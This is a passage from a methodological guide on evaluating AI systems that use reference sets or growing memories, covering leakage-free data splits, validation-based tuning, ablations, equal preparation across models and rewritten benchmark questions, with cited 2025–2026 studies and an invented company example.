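The company then divides the labelled messages. Suppose it has 6,000 and wants 4,500 for the reference set, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the test. If it divides them at random, and a test message has one near-duplicate in the archive, there is a 75% chance that the near-duplicate is in the reference set. With three near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is there rises to 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

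To avoid this, the designers can link two messages if they come from the same customer and concern the same parcel, if they follow the same template, or if an overlap check flags them as near-duplicates. Messages connected by a chain of links form one group, and each group goes entirely into one part. If A is linked to B and B is linked to C, all three stay together, even if A and C have little in common.

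Loose links can join most of an archive into one group, so someone should read a sample from the largest groups before accepting them. Dividing by group can also leave a small team with hardly any test messages, which the designers can fix by moving whole groups into the test set.

The right unit for grouping isn't always obvious. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 4,455 shopping instructions from the WebShop benchmark, 400 to build an agent's memory and 4,055 to test it. They say they counted instructions linked to products rather than unique texts, so two entries could contain the same instruction.

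A split by date is better for forecasting next month's accuracy. The reference set holds messages from before a chosen date, and the test holds later ones. Some test messages will then repeat stored ones, as they would in real use, so the designers shouldn't remove them by grouping.

### Fix the reference set, then choose the settings

The designers should save a dated copy of the reference set before they run the test. If they add examples to the set after reading the system's mistakes on the test, they may include the test's answers or reworded versions of them. They can add such examples for the next version of the system, but they will need a new test for it.

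Settings such as the number of neighbours k, the blending weight λ, and the layer and strength for steering should be chosen using the validation questions. Yin and colleagues' memory system has more than a dozen such settings, including two thresholds for storing a lesson, a minimum similarity for retrieving one, and a limit of three lessons per decision.

Choosing settings by their scores on the test itself favours settings that got lucky. Suppose a designer tries 20 settings on 1,000 questions, and each setting has a true accuracy of 80%. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best score would be about 82.4% on average. In practice, the errors are correlated because every setting is tested on the same questions, so the real effect is smaller. Bean and colleagues warn of a similar problem across a whole field. When many researchers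 try to improve on one benchmark, the methods they keep may suit that benchmark in particular.

The validation questions must also be separate from the reference set. If the reference set contains copies of them, the neighbours' labels will look more reliable than they are, and the designers will choose a λ that is too high for new messages.

### Run the comparisons that explain the score

A single accuracy figure can't show where an improvement came from. These invented results for the company use a split by date:

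| System | Labelled messages it can use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | None | 64% |
| Copying the nearest label | 4,500 | 79% |
| Frozen model with the reference set | 4,500 | 86% |
| Frozen model with the purged set | 4,420 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned model | 4,500 | 87% |

The reference set raises the frozen model's accuracy by 22 points, to 86%. Copying labels from the set without a language model gets 79%, so the model adds 7 points to a plain lookup. Overlap between the reference set and the test accounts for 2 points. Fine-tuning on the same labels gets 87%, about the same as the frozen model with the reference set, so the company would need a reason other than accuracy to prefer a reference set, such as being able to correct an entry.

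Every system in the table should get the same 500 validation messages for choosing its settings. When the frozen model is tested without the reference set, its prompt should still list the teams and the required format. Otherwise, some of the 22 points would come from telling the model which answers are possible. A run with randomly chosen examples in the prompt separates that effect from the benefit of finding examples similar to the message.

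### Should every model get the same preparation?

Comparing different models raises the same problem, because one of them may have had far more practice at the task during training. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that researchers should give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Their concern is legitimate practice, not leaked test questions. A model can get better at multiple-choice tests by practising on other multiple-choice questions, which makes comparisons misleading.

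They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, some trained before November 2023 and some after. To compare models that had used similar amounts of training computation, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point on the log scale where models start to beat guessing. The accuracy of guessing is r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The main number is θ, the newer models' average lead, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

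The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to about half a point or less on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The models also moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking.

Two further experiments support their explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only the older models, these outperformed their untouched versions much as the newer models had outperformed the older ones. Giving both groups the same further training removed the newer models' lead. The researchers also changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models had no significant lead when the researchers scored each answer by its probability as a continuation of the question. When the prompt listed the options as in MMLU, they led by 12 points on ARC and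 11 on HellaSwag. Memorised test answers wouldn't easily explain why the lead depended on the format.

The same preparation didn't remove every difference. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The training data may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. With the test cut to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and not significant.

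The method also assumes that every model has had enough extra training that more would make no difference. It requires access to the weights, and fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 chips. The result describes what a model can do after the extra training, which may differ from how it performs without it. The extra training also doesn't remove test answers that a model has already memorised.

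In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16% depending on the source. They propose training each model on one labelled question and then on the unlabelled test questions, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. The choice of labelled question changed the result by less than 1%.

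In published results, versions of a 7-billion-parameter maths model given extra training in reasoning beat the original by an average of 27 points. After this preparation, the gap almost disappeared, though a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

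For frozen models, the nearest equivalent is to give each one the same reference set, the same instructions and the same chance to choose settings. This prepares a model less well than fine-tuning on 100,000 questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note of prompt examples in general, so some difference in preparation may remain. It is still much fairer than comparing a model that has a reference set with one that doesn't.

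### Stores that grow during use

Some systems add to their reference sets as they work, so the set is slightly different for each question. The simplest way to test such a system is to let it add to its set while it works on some tasks, then freeze the set and test the system on other tasks.

Yin and colleagues do this with Anchor, a memory of written lessons for agents. After a task, the system writes lessons about the most important decisions. It then replays each decision with and without the lesson, and stores the lesson only if it shifts the agent's preferences far enough in the right direction. The agent built its memory on 200 household tasks from a text game called ALFWorld and 400 WebShop tasks. The researchers then tested it on 402 other ALFWorld tasks and 4,055 other WebShop tasks. During the test, the agent could read the memory, but the memory was fixed.

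With the frozen model Qwen3.5-27B, the agent completed 61.2% of the held-out household tasks without memory, 73.4% with every lesson stored, and 96.3% with the filtered lessons. Yin and colleagues report the held-out score separately from the curve showing the agent's success rate while it was building the memory. The memory was changing throughout, and each point on the curve covers a different set of tasks. *EvoDisco* (2026), another system for agents, similarly has its agent go through a stream of tasks once, then makes the memory read-only for the final test.

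Freezing the store may not reflect how the company works. If staff correct misdirected messages every evening, Tuesday's system can fairly use Monday's labels. An online test follows the same timetable. For n messages in order, with correct teams yₜ, the accuracy is

accuracy = (number of messages for which f(xₜ; Rₜ) = yₜ) / n

where Rₜ contains only the labels that would have been available before message xₜ arrived. The system must answer each message before it receives that message's label. Learning from earlier test answers is legitimate here because the real system would have them too. It wouldn't be legitimate for an agent whose users never tell it the right answer.

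Task order matters even without labels, so every system in a comparison should get the tasks in the same order. *EvoWeave* follows this rule, and its agents attempt each task only once.

A report should give separate results for each pass through the same questions. In *MedEvoEval* (2026), an AI doctor worked through the same 500 patient records several times. Its pass rate was 5.6% without memory, 9.6% on the first pass with an initially empty memory, 24.4% on the second pass and 28.4% on the third. The agent had already seen every case before the second pass, so the later gains mix general learning with memories of particular patients. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on 200 different cases from the same source. The agent with the mature memory used fewer turns and had a higher overall utility score, after correction for comparing seven outcomes. It kept writing to its memory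 during this test, so these results are still for a growing memory rather than a fixed one.

Many online tests also only approximate a real stream. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Live-Evo* that most self-improving systems imitate a stream by dividing up a fixed benchmark. If the company shuffled a year's messages, the system could learn from December complaints before answering January ones. The test also couldn't show what happens when a new courier brings a new kind of problem.

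A single average can hide improvement as the store grows. If accuracy in four successive blocks of messages is 70%, 76%, 80% and 82%, the average is 77%, but the system is now at about 82%. This rise might come from the growing store or from easier messages in the later blocks. *GenMem* (2026) describes a way to separate these explanations. After each block, the system answers a fixed set of other questions without storing anything from them. A second copy, whose store never changes, follows the same schedule. The difference between the two copies' results estimates what the growing store contributes, and a bootstrap over tasks and random seeds gives the uncertainty.

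### Learning from test questions without their labels

A system can also adapt to test questions without seeing any answers. *TTHE* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Test-Time Harness Evolution, in which a frozen model improves its harness, the surrounding program that writes prompts, runs tools and checks results. For each batch of test questions, the model reads records of earlier attempts and proposes changes to the harness. The same model then judges the resulting versions and picks one, whose answers become the final answers.

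The system can see the questions, error messages and any public tests. It can't see the correct answers, hidden tests or final scores, including scores from earlier batches. The researchers call their evaluation transductive, meaning the system adapts to the same questions it will be scored on. The score therefore measures how well the system does when it can study a whole batch before answering. That setup wouldn't suit a company that has to answer each message immediately.

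On 50 database-query questions from a benchmark called BIRD, average accuracy rose from 12.7% to 48.7%. But the researchers chose these questions from ones that the original program had repeatedly missed, so its score was bound to be low. They say the result doesn't describe the full benchmark.

Extra attempts explain little of the gain. In a separate comparison, running the original program ten times and taking a vote raised accuracy only from 12% to 16%, while the evolving program reached 50%. The evolving program reached 44% when it started afresh with each batch, so carrying changes forward added three correct answers.

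Nie and colleagues also measured how much the withheld labels could have helped. If the judge had used the correct answers to pick the best available program for each batch, accuracy would have been 64%, so showing it the labels could have added 14 points without improving the programs. Accuracy on these questions also varied with the settings, from 38% to 50% across the seven combinations they tried.

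### Writing new test questions

Removing benchmark answers from the reference set doesn't help if the model has memorised them in training. Testing on new questions can avoid both problems. The company gets new questions every day, but researchers who use public benchmarks have to write them.

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SeedRG, which rewrites existing questions that come with supporting text. It maps the people, places and facts in each question, then replaces the names with invented ones of the same type throughout the question, text and answer. One original question is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, who is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is Mellow Vibes Harmony and the singer is Galician-Welsh. SeedRG checks that the chain of reasoning has the same structure,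 and rejects any question that a model answers correctly without the text in any of three tries.

These are GPT-5's results:

| Dataset | No text: original | No text: rewritten | Correct text: original | Correct text: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| QASC | 75.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

Rewriting removed most of the answers GPT-5 could give from memory, partly because the filter rejects questions a model can answer that way. But accuracy also fell when GPT-5 had the correct text, by about 41 points on HotpotQA.

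Losing the help of memory explains only part of that fall. Suppose that, when given the text, GPT-5 still correctly answers every question it can answer from memory. It then answered (83.8 − 50.0)/50.0, or about 68%, of the other original questions correctly by reading. For the rewritten questions, the same calculation gives (43.2 − 1.4)/98.6, or about 42%. The rewritten questions therefore seem harder to answer from the text, even though the reasoning has the same structure. Unfamiliar names may make the text harder to follow, or the replacements may have introduced inconsistencies.

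Liu and colleagues report that the rewritten questions also reveal differences between retrieval systems. With GPT-5, four systems scored within 3 points of one another on the original HotpotQA questions but up to 18 points apart on the rewritten ones. There were only 74 questions, so each new score has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, and only the larger differences are convincing.

If the original version of a rewritten question is still in the labelled reference set, a similarity search may find it and give the model the old answer, "Italian-Scottish", which is wrong for the rewritten question. The test then also measures how well the model ignores a misleading example. Designers who don't want to measure this should remove the original questions from the set.

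### What to disclose

Bean and colleagues turned their review into a checklist for people who create benchmarks. It covers contamination and statistics, but it has no items about examples that a system may look up during a test. A paper that uses a reference set should therefore disclose more:

| What to disclose | Closest item in the 2025 checklist |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about the model or the model with its references | Define what is being measured |
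| The sources of the questions, and how they were grouped and split | Document any reused dataset |
| The overlap check, its threshold, what it found and the score with a purged set | Test for contamination |
| The reference set's size, contents and date | None |
| All labels used, including for validation, and the number of settings tried | None |
| Scores for the model alone, nearest-label copying and fine-tuning on the same labels | None |
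| For a growing store, the order of questions, when labels arrived and the number of passes | None |
| The number of different questions and groups, with an interval for each main difference | Report sample size and uncertainty |

The last row requires little more than ordinary statistics, but only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
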